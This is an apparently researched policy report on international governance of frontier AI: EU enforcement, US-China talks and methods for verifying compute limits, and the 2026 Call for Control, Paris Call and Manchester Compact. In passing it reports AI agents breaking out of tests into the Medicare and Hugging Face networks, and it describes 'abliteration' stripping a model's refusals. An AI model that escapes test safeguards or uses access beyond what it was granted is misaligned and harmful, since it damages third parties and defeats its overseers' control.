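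When a developer withholds a model from Europe, Europe also loses the use of that model for defence. Virkkunen said in July that models with strong cyber capabilities must be safe and that Europeans must be able to use them. Agents running on the withheld model in an American laboratory could still break into the network of a hospital in Lyon. The Commission's power to restrict a model has the same limit, because it can stop sales in Europe but not development elsewhere.

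The US government could also forbid a company to comply, and an American developer would probably rather pay a European fine than break American law. Bloomberg expects even the planned proceedings to increase tension with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

### Answers that nobody has checked

Most of the information the Commission receives comes from the developers themselves, so an official may read that a model passed its safety tests without knowing whether the tests were any good. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on such self-reporting. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about, for example, their use of computing power and their test results.

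The company may not know the truth either. Virkkunen said developers sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing. If someone had asked OpenAI about the Medicare breach in the weeks before the company discovered it, OpenAI could have honestly said it knew of no breach.

Developers can answer some questions on paper, though, such as how many incidents they have recorded, which outside evaluators they hired and what they let those evaluators see. A penalty for misleading answers gives a developer's lawyers a reason to check the figures, and officials who put the same questions to ten companies can notice when one reports no incidents and the others report dozens. Neither documents nor the Commission's own tests can yet settle whether a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested. A developer's written admission of this is still useful to the Commission, because Article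 55 obliges the developer to assess and reduce the risk anyway, and officials can then ask on what basis it decided to release the model.

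## Talks between the United States and China, and the problem of verification

The European Commission can question American and Chinese developers under the same law, but the United States and China have no such power over each other's companies. The two governments have discussed AI officially since 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for serious incidents. They have not agreed on any limit for frontier models, and neither could check whether the other was complying with one.

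### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement.

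In Lima that November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections. The two governments could agree to it easily because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on governing it, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP. Officials discussed AI again during trade talks just before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these exchanges candid and constructive.

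After the visit, each government published its own account of the agreements. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists the same items but calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

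More importantly, neither account specified what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

On 10 November Bessent said the United States expected the dialogue to let the two sides exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance this work.

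Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may or may not count as the promised exchange. Their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials or testers, or said that the incident channel is working.

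The main results come from American accounts of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both phrases, but the second is much narrower. An air force makes thousands of small decisions a day, such as which radar signal to examine first, and the narrower phrase would leave nearly all of them to machines. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally, saying he wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*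 (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

Trump announced the other result on 20 November. He worried that the technology "may be too super" and said he and Xi would therefore create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

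### What each government will accept

The day before he announced the guardrails, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would control or stifle the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Trump objects mainly to international bodies and would accept a deal between two leaders. Joint guardrails are harder to reconcile with his statement in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), because a guardrail that never slows any developer would do little.

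The American government gives two reasons for refusing to slow down. Trump wants to preserve the country's lead. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. If he is right, slowing down would make Americans less safe even if it made the technology safer. His argument depends on the main danger coming from Chinese models. It applies less to accidents with American models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

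Trump chose a voluntary agreement with companies instead of binding limits. On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. It may improve what American companies do, but it cannot give Beijing much assurance because a company could stop complying without breaking any law.

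Congress might go further than the president. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed. Overriding a veto would take 67, and the Democrats will have 56. The Senate also needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, so a binding agreement with China would require Republican votes even under a president who supported it.

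China regulates AI more heavily at home. Since 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to assess the services' security and register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules mainly govern what a model tells its users and do not limit how capable it can be. More recent Chinese documents address frontier risks. GCSP describes a framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, that has a separate tier for the most advanced systems. GCSP also describes a policy, written by the Shanghai AI Lab with the consultancy Concordia AI, that requires tests for extreme risks before release.

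China calls for shared international institutions and shared technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A year later Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and urged countries to use open-source models. China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

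This position suits a country that trails at the frontier and cannot buy the best American chips. An organisation that spreads access to AI would help Chinese companies find users and would win China support among developing countries. The proposal may still be sincere, since poorer countries do want the technology. But China does not appear to have offered a binding limit on its own most capable models, so neither government has yet proposed to the other an agreement that would need strict verification.

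### The dangers both sides name

The two governments disagree much less about what could go wrong. The article that GCSP republished lists four dangers that recur in official documents from many countries, including the United States and China: cyberattacks on essential systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Bessent has named all but manipulation as possible subjects for the dialogue. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account relayed by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*.

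When governments agree on a list of risks, that is weak evidence that they agree on how large each risk is. Two governments can both sign a text that mentions losing control of AI even if one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

Scientists from the two countries have gone into more detail than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that governments could verify.

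Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because the participants do not speak for their governments. A scientist can therefore discuss a concession that an official could not mention without seeming to offer it. But nobody has to act on the result. More than two years after the Beijing statement set out its red lines, neither government had adopted them as law.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose the two governments agreed that no company would use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model until outside experts had approved its safety plan. Neither would know if the other country's companies trained such a model in-house without approval. In an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to, this ignorance alone can restart the race. It also harms a state that keeps its promise, because its rival cannot see the restraint and so is not reassured by it.

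A rule about computing power is easier to check than a rule about capability, because chips are physical objects and use a lot of electricity. GCSP reports that South Korea uses the 10²⁶ figure as a reference point, that TC260's advanced tier begins near it, and that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress proposes a comparable threshold. The 10²⁶ figure is ten times the EU's threshold.

If 100,000 chips each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 140 megawatts. A data centre of that size is easy to find, but a twelve-day training run inside it is much harder to observe. An inspector who visited four times a year would probably miss it.

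### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is among the most detailed studies of how states could check each other's compliance. It considers rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and identifies six largely independent ways to verify them. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify such rules, but that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

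The main methods differ in what they would show and what a state would have to give up.

| Method | Could detect | Would miss | Would reveal to the rival | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Missing or undeclared chips | What the chips are doing | The size of a country's computing capacity | Early location software; no shared register |
| Monitoring large data centres | New sites, and changes in activity | Which model is running, and why | How busy each site is | Satellites in use; secure devices in development |
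| Inspecting training records | A declared run that broke the rules | Work that left no record | Data and methods, unless protected | Research |
| On-site inspection | Equipment that does not match a declaration | Activity between visits | Layout and security of the site | Routine in arms control; no procedure for AI |
| Whistleblowers | Concealment that employees know about | Anything employees do not notice or dare not report | Whatever the informant discloses | Some domestic channels; none between the two countries |
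| Intelligence | Activity that a state has not declared | Anything outside an agency's reach | Little, unless a state publishes its evidence | In use, with unknown coverage |

A register of advanced AI chips would begin at the factory, since few companies can make them. Inspectors would record each chip when it was made and later check, partly by remote means, that the declared owner still had it. For a remote check, a server in a known place sends a request that only that chip can answer and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that the chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for customers that estimates a chip's location from such delays.

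China would have to trust that an American chip reported nothing else. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned American proposals to add tracking to chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A device designed by both countries might be more acceptable than a feature controlled by one country's company.

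American export policy also affects how much such a register could cover. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they are allowed to buy, while China tries to build its own. Wiblin thinks tighter controls would strengthen the American position if the United States ever wanted a treaty, which is plausible because China would have more to gain from a deal. But if China made all its own chips, other countries could count them only with its consent, whereas American companies have at least some records of the chips they sell.

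Satellite images of data centres show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and can be collected without any state's permission. Epoch AI already uses them to estimate the capacity of the largest sites. Capacity is a poor guide to what a site is used for, though, because a data centre that serves millions of customers may draw as much power as one that trains a new model.

Inspectors could learn more from devices inside the building. Chips that train one large model together exchange data almost constantly, so the traffic between them differs from that of chips used to answer separate questions. A device that measured only the volume and timing of the traffic could help distinguish the two uses without reading the data. Both states would have to examine the device before installation, the inspecting state to check that it reported accurately and the host to check that it was not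 a spying tool.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to inspect training records, and later work builds on it. Under this proposal, the chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, and the developer keeps a record of its training data, code and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector picks a snapshot, asks the developer to show which training run it came from, and repeats a short part of that run to check whether it gives the same result.

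The inspector can check a random sample of the snapshots. If 1 per cent of them came from undeclared training, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That holds whether there are 100,000 snapshots or 10 million, provided that they are genuine and cover all the relevant chips. Repeating part of a run is a less exact check, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors need a margin that allows for harmless differences but is narrow enough to expose a false record.

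Training records are also among a developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers hope that a computer trusted by both sides could repeat the calculation and report only whether the developer followed the rule. Building a machine that American and Chinese security agencies would both trust may be harder than writing the software for it.

**Inspectors.** On-site inspection has the longest history of these methods. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases and watch the gates of a missile factory. They were looking for missiles, which are large and have only one purpose. Inspectors at a data centre would find the same kind of chip whether the owner was forecasting the weather or training a frontier model. Their visits would be most useful in support of the other methods, for example to count chips and check that nobody had tampered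 with the monitoring devices.

Employees could help with verification because they may know the purpose of a project that leaves no useful trace on satellite images. But an engineer in Hangzhou who told Washington about such a project, or one in San Francisco who told Beijing, could be prosecuted as a spy. The two governments would need to name a body to which employees could lawfully report, and promise not to punish those who did. Nothing in the September agreement suggests that either government has considered this.

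Intelligence agencies can monitor a rival without its permission, but what they learn is hard to use. A government that accuses its rival of a breach may have to reveal a source to prove it, and the rival can dismiss an accusation made without proof. How much the two countries already know about each other's laboratories is uncertain. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is stealing American models and so has more access to them than the US government does, but no public evidence settles the question.

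Several imperfect verification methods can work well in combination. If three methods each had an even chance of detecting a breach, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all three missed it would be one in eight. With six methods, it would be one in 64. In practice the failures would be partly related, because the same government controls the chips, the buildings and the staff. Even so, a state considering a breach would have to account for all the methods at once.

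None of this would establish that a model is safe. A developer could obey every rule on computing power and still produce a model that acts against its instructions, and inspectors who repeated its training perfectly would only reproduce that model. Better training methods also make any fixed limit less effective, so GCSP's article recommends that governments review the threshold as algorithms improve.

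### Open-weight models

Verification of training works for an open-weight model until its release. Training a large open-weight model takes the same chips as training a closed one, so verifiers could use the methods above to enforce a rule requiring tests before release. After release, nobody can count the copies or know who has them. Running or altering a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, so much of it would fall below any threshold designed for frontier training.

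Openness also helps verification. A rival can run its own tests on a published model instead of relying on a report, as UK AISI and CAISI did with China's Kimi K3. Chinese evaluators cannot examine closed American models in the same way.

The May proposal to keep advanced models from terrorists conflicts with open release, because terrorists could download an open model like anyone else. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would hurt China more, since its companies and diplomacy rely on open models, while a limit on the size of training runs would hurt the United States more. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. Each country could therefore push for the restriction that would hurt it least. A bargain might combine the two, but inspectors would then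 have to check for different things in each country.

Even a well-verified agreement between the United States and China would not cover open-weight models already released, or developers elsewhere who build on them. How much this matters depends on how dangerous those models are. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only at the frontier, a delay of a few months before they spread would still give banks and hospitals time to repair their systems.

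### What can begin without verification

Some argue that an agreement should wait until each side can check the other's compliance. Their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without any system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. An unverified limit on AI could also allow secret violations, leaving the more honest state behind. It might be worse than no agreement if it persuaded that state to stop looking for violations.

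Nicolas Miailhe, who wrote the Korea Times article and co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, favours starting earlier. He points to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which gave states common definitions and a forum to compare data but set no binding limits on harmful chemicals. Weeks later, scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 governments agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Because they had already settled the definitions, they could act quickly once the evidence was undeniable.

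The ozone case gives more reason for hope about definitions than about evidence. Anyone with the right instruments could measure the hole, and it grew slowly enough for governments to agree on a treaty in time. But the directors of UK AISI warn that clear evidence of accelerating AI may appear only after the acceleration has begun. Miailhe wants a slowdown first, to give governments time to develop ways to verify compliance. Each government would then have to make the hardest promise, to slow its own companies, before it could check whether the others were keeping theirs.

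Governments need much less trust to warn each other of an incident than to limit AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct line in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit strategic weapons. Each wanted the other to have it, because a misunderstanding could have destroyed both countries. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Californian laboratory and entered a Chinese power company's network, both governments would want Beijing to know at once what had happened.

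Warnings also need some verification. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the receiving side would want logs or other evidence to compare with its own. The receiving side may also refuse to talk, as China's defence ministry did in February 2023 when it declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The two militaries promised in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that both see this weakness.

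The case for waiting is therefore strong for limits on training, but weak for incident warnings and exchanges of testing methods, because a dishonest partner gains little from them. It does not justify postponing work on verification itself. The unfinished technologies that Baker and colleagues describe will be ready when a crisis makes both governments want a limit only if somebody builds and tests them beforehand. The two countries could first try some of them on a modest promise, such as exchanging lists of their largest data centres, which each side could compare with its own satellite images.

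## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Call

Most governments have no frontier developer to restrain and no part in the talks between the United States and China. In the autumn of 2026, some of them tried to gain influence by acting together. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which sets out what companies, governments and the United Nations should do. On 9 November, a smaller group of governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Neither document is legally binding.

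### Three requests in 250 words

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control the day before Trump, Macron and other leaders addressed the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is fewer than 250 words long. As a reason to act now, the leaders cite AI systems that had recently bypassed test safeguards and entered real systems without permission. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, may have had a more recent case in mind than the other leaders did. His office had learned of the Medicare breach two days before the launch, and he announced it three days after.

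The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word here because a company can withdraw a testing requirement it sets for itself, and only a government can stop it from doing so. The leaders do not ask governments to require testing by law.

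The signatories want governments and regional organisations to establish common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This access would matter a good deal to Kenya, a signatory that belongs to the Network but has no assurance of seeing other members' confidential results.

The most far-reaching request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

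### What the institution would do

The institution would set common standards and "enable" verification, which could mean sending its own inspectors or only approving methods for others to use. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines similar roles, though the leaders do not name any institution as a model.

States would agree in advance on a level of capability, somebody would measure new models against it, and the institution would have the power to convene governments when a model reached it. The states would not have to agree beforehand on how dangerous that capability was or what to do about it, only that it would justify a meeting. A government that doubts the danger gives up very little by accepting this, whereas a limit on training could make it lose a lead over its rivals.

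The leaders left most of the design open:

- which capabilities the thresholds would cover, and at what level
- who would decide that a model had crossed one, and on the basis of whose tests
- whether developers would have to report models that they use only in-house
- whether verification would apply to companies, to states or to both
- what states could do once they had met
- who could join, who would pay, and when the work should begin

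Hindustan Times (2026) also notes that the Call creates no UN agency and no compulsory testing, and that governments would still have to negotiate the details. The newspaper places the proposed institution within the UN framework, but the Call itself does not specify this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

Even a threshold that looks precise can be disputed. Suppose states had agreed to meet as soon as a model could take over the simulated network in The Last Ones, the British cyber test. Claude Mythos Preview did this in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version did it in 6 of 10 a month later. The states would have met in April if one success were enough, but not until May if the model had to succeed in most attempts. Either way, they would have relied on testers from Britain, which did not sign the Call. In September, those testers could not have warned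 the states about Mythos 5.1, because they had no access to it at launch.

### The Security Council debate

On 23 September the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security at the request of France, which held the Council's presidency that month. The invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, all four said that the speed of AI development creates risks and is hard to regulate.

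The heads of the two frontier companies asked governments to take a larger role. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Amodei wanted international agreements that would ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, set common standards for testing models, strengthen verification and require reports of serious incidents. Much of his list matches the Call for Control.

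According to Iran's Mehr News Agency, Amodei also told the Council that no company, government or political leader could manage the technology's opportunities and risks alone. Bengio said that no single government could contain the threat and, like Amodei, was speaking about control rather than understanding.

The members of the Council disagreed mainly about who should make the rules. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulator and said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. He wanted governments to build their own expertise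 and share good practice. Russia's deputy ambassador also thought each state should decide on its own controls, and wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and by consensus.

The United States and Russia both have a veto in the Security Council, so it is unlikely to create the institution that the Call proposes. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which set up the UN's scientific panel in 2025. The Assembly could create a new institution over American objections, but that institution would then have little chance of gaining access to American laboratories.

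Poorer countries complained instead that they had too little say. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, in The Straits Times, quotes her and reports that 128 delegations raised AI in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology in his speech there, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

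Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave protecting the public to private companies. He asked for rigorous testing, more insight into what the companies do, and better defences for when testing fails. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described UK AISI as working "hand in glove with the United States". The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked that new models be kept from the institute.

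### Three commitments in Paris

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video link. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists among them the leaders of Britain, Japan, Canada and five other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and executives from seven companies. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and AI executives had begun at the G7 summit in Évian in June. That evening the Élysée released the agreed text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

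The signatories declare that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks", because frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects. The declaration goes further than earlier official statements in that it names companies and two of the leading developers signed it. Like those statements, it concerns managing the risks, not understanding them.

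The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains three commitments. In each, the signatories promise some things outright and only recognise the value of others.

| Subject | What they "commit" or "agree" to do | What they only "recognise", "acknowledge" or consider exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | The part the Network can play in making methods and results comparable |
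| Responsibility | Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; build ways to shut models down | The need for laws that clarify who answers for large-scale damage; the risk when people remove a model's safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring inside companies |
| Information sharing and early warning | Share information and have early warning systems, in general terms; offer whistleblowers confidential channels | The value of common incident categories and timely reports; whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

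**Evaluation.** The promise to publish findings is fairly firm, and a public repository would help governments without their own testers. The text lists only what the repository "could" contain, such as testing tools and the results of stress tests. It does not specify who decides which findings are too sensitive to publish, so each evaluator will presumably decide for itself.

**Responsibility.** The document's toughest-sounding promise, "strict compliance" with safety standards, covers only standards that a competent national authority has established or recognised. Where a state has no such standards, a company has nothing to comply with. In the EU, the promise adds little because the AI Act already binds the same developers.

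Developers also promise to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate", in proportion to the risk, and in line with existing practices and arrangements. Under these conditions, Anthropic could probably have signed the Paris Call in August and still withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September by counting its coordination with the White House as an existing arrangement.

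The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is more substantial, because it covers training and internal use as well as models on sale. Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. But the developers promise only to be able to stop a model, and they don't name a level of danger at which they would do so. The promise is also limited to operations within their control, so it excludes copies of open-weight models that other people run.

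The developers acknowledge that those copies are at risk of "abliteration", a technique that finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse requests. They promise nothing specific in response. Several signatories publish or host open-weight models, which may explain the caution.

The Paris Call's wording is weakest on sharing information about incidents. The signatories recognise the value "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they do not commit to setting one up. They name no deadline for reports and no office to receive them. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after discovering it, and another such delay would not break any specific promise in the Paris Call.

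Readers of the press coverage could easily miss these differences. According to ABC Color's account of the French presidency's communiqué, policymakers committed to clarifying liability, and the signatories committed to strengthening incident reports. In the text itself, they only recognise the need to clarify liability and the value of strengthening incident reports.

### Who signed and who stayed away

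| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway; on the Dutch list also Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
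| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; on the Canadian list also Sakana AI |
| Others | President of the European Commission | On the Canadian list: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| Notable absentees | United States, China, Britain, France | United States, China, Google, Meta |

Both texts stayed open for others to join, so the table shows the Call for Control as of 21 September and the Paris Call as of 10 November.

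Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories disagree. The Canadian prime minister's office named six states and ten companies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The Dutch government named nine states and nine companies on the morning of 10 November. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) still counted six states that evening, so a change to the list may not explain the difference. The nine states on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, including France. The Dutch government may therefore have listed attendees as signatories, and it is uncertain whether Britain and Japan signed.

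If the shorter list is right, France was the only state in Paris that had not already signed the Call for Control. The Paris Call's main addition was the companies, but no Chinese developer is on either list, and neither are Google, Meta or xAI. Those three had all signed the White House accord in September, so they do not seem to object to voluntary promises in general.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signed the Call for Control, but no official EU representative took part in the Paris meeting, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The meeting dealt with evaluation and incident reports, and the EU is the only authority that can already require both from developers by law.

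### Whether the Paris Call has any force

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

A comparison with the 2024 Seoul commitments supports the criticism. In Seoul, companies set their own risk limits, but they accepted a condition under which they would have to stop. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat that condition.

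The French presidency says the text brings together, for the first time, company commitments to an internationally coordinated response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim is somewhat overstated, given what happened in Seoul. The newer element is that governments and companies accepted duties in the same document, including a duty for governments to protect whistleblowers. Macron said he had obtained commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and holding developers responsible.

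A better defence may be the ozone precedent cited by Nicolas Miailhe, whose platform, AI Safety Connect, is one of the civil society signatories. Shared definitions helped prepare governments for the ozone treaties, and a common format for test results and a public repository could do the same for binding limits on AI. This would answer CeSIA's objection only if the signatories build the format and the repository, and they have not said when they will.

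They may also find it hard to agree on a single framework. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on assessing risk but said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain stayed out of the Call for Control and began work on its own agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relayed a Politico report on 22 September that the prime minister would use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue a global deal as an "honest broker". The London think tank Chatham House, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), called Britain "noticeably absent" from the Call, whose signatories are arguably all middle powers, and suggested that Britain help coordinate them.

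Burnham gave more detail on 30 November, when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, as 10 Downing Street sets them out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
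- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The leaders' summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times reports that Burnham admitted the world could not wait that long to act. UK AISI is supposed to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

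The guardrails on openness and outside checks largely repeat the two Calls, and companies could begin to follow them at once. The guardrail on control is much harder to meet because, as UK AISI's directors had just warned Burnham, nobody can yet show that current techniques will control much more capable systems. Governments can require developers to look for better techniques, but they cannot ensure control by signing a promise. Burnham's four points do not mention capability thresholds or an international institution.

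Few people know what form the compact would take, according to Politico reporting carried in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One senior figure familiar with the government's discussions described it as almost a "coalition of the willing", the term for the countries that have planned security guarantees for Ukraine. Politico expects Burnham to start with private talks and avoid any major move in Miami, where he takes over the presidency from Trump.

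The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects British commentary on the plan. Robert Booth of The Guardian compared the role Burnham seeks to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought Burnham's slowness to take AI seriously reflected poorly on him, but that Britain could gain influence by working on open-weight models and building many more data centres. Beijing may not regard Britain as a neutral go-between, because Britain is a close ally of the United States and its institute needs American permission to test the newest American models.

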